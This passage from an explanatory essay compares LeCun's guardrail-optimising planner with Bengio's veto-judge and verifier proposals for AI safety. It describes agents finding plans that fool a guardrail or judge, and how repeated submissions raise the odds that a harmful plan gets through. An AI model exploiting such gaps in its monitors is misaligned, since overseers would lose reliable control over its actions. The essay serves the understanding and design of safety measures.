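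LeCun's and Bengio's designs have more in common than their public disagreement suggests. In both, a world model predicts without pursuing goals, and guardrails score the predictions. But in LeCun's agent, the planner uses the guardrail's gradient to find plans that score well, including plans that score well by mistake, whereas in Bengio's proposal, a separate system vetoes finished plans. An agent that sees only that system's decisions has a harder time finding its mistakes.

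A veto doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the judge misses one harmful plan in 100 and the agent submits 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. Designers would have to limit the number of attempts or stop the agent after a run of rejections. The judge also has to learn what counts as harm, so it has the same gap that LeCun left in the intrinsic cost. Bengio expects an honest estimate of uncertainty to help, since the judge can reject a strange plan when its uncertainty is high.

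In a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio also warns that intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether they belong to the AI or to the humans who control it. LeCun's guardrail of submission addresses the first danger but makes the second worse, because a fully obedient machine also obeys a malicious owner. Preventing this would require other guardrails that overrule the owner, who would then have a motive to remove them.

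### Adding a verifier

In 2024, a group that included Bengio and Russell proposed guaranteed safe AI, an approach with three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI's actions will meet the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that they will. LeCun's architecture has counterparts for the first two, the learned world model and the guardrails, but it has no verifier, and its planner stops searching once it finds a good plan.

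The missing part matters most when the future is uncertain. Suppose the child takes ten steps, each to the left or right, which gives 1,024 possible futures, and exactly one ends in a burn. A planner that samples 20 futures at random will miss that one 98% of the time and treat the plan as safe, whereas a verifier has to cover all 1,024.

The verifier can check every path the child could take with a single calculation for each moment of the plan. If she moves at no more than 1 metre per second, then after two seconds she is within 2 metres of where she started. A robot 3.5 metres from her starting point at that moment is at least 1.5 metres from her, whichever way she went.

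Such a proof is easy when a formula gives the child's position, but difficult when a learned world model predicts it. The verifier would have to bound the outputs of a network with millions of parameters over a whole region of states, and the bounds tend to widen at each step. If each prediction doubled the uncertainty, an uncertainty of 1 centimetre would grow to 1.28 metres after seven steps, and the verifier would reject almost every plan in an ordinary kitchen.

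A verifier would replace the search's best guess with a proof, but the proof would still apply only to the model. A child running at 3 metres per second can cover 6 metres in two seconds and end up well past the robot, yet the calculation above would still have certified the plan.
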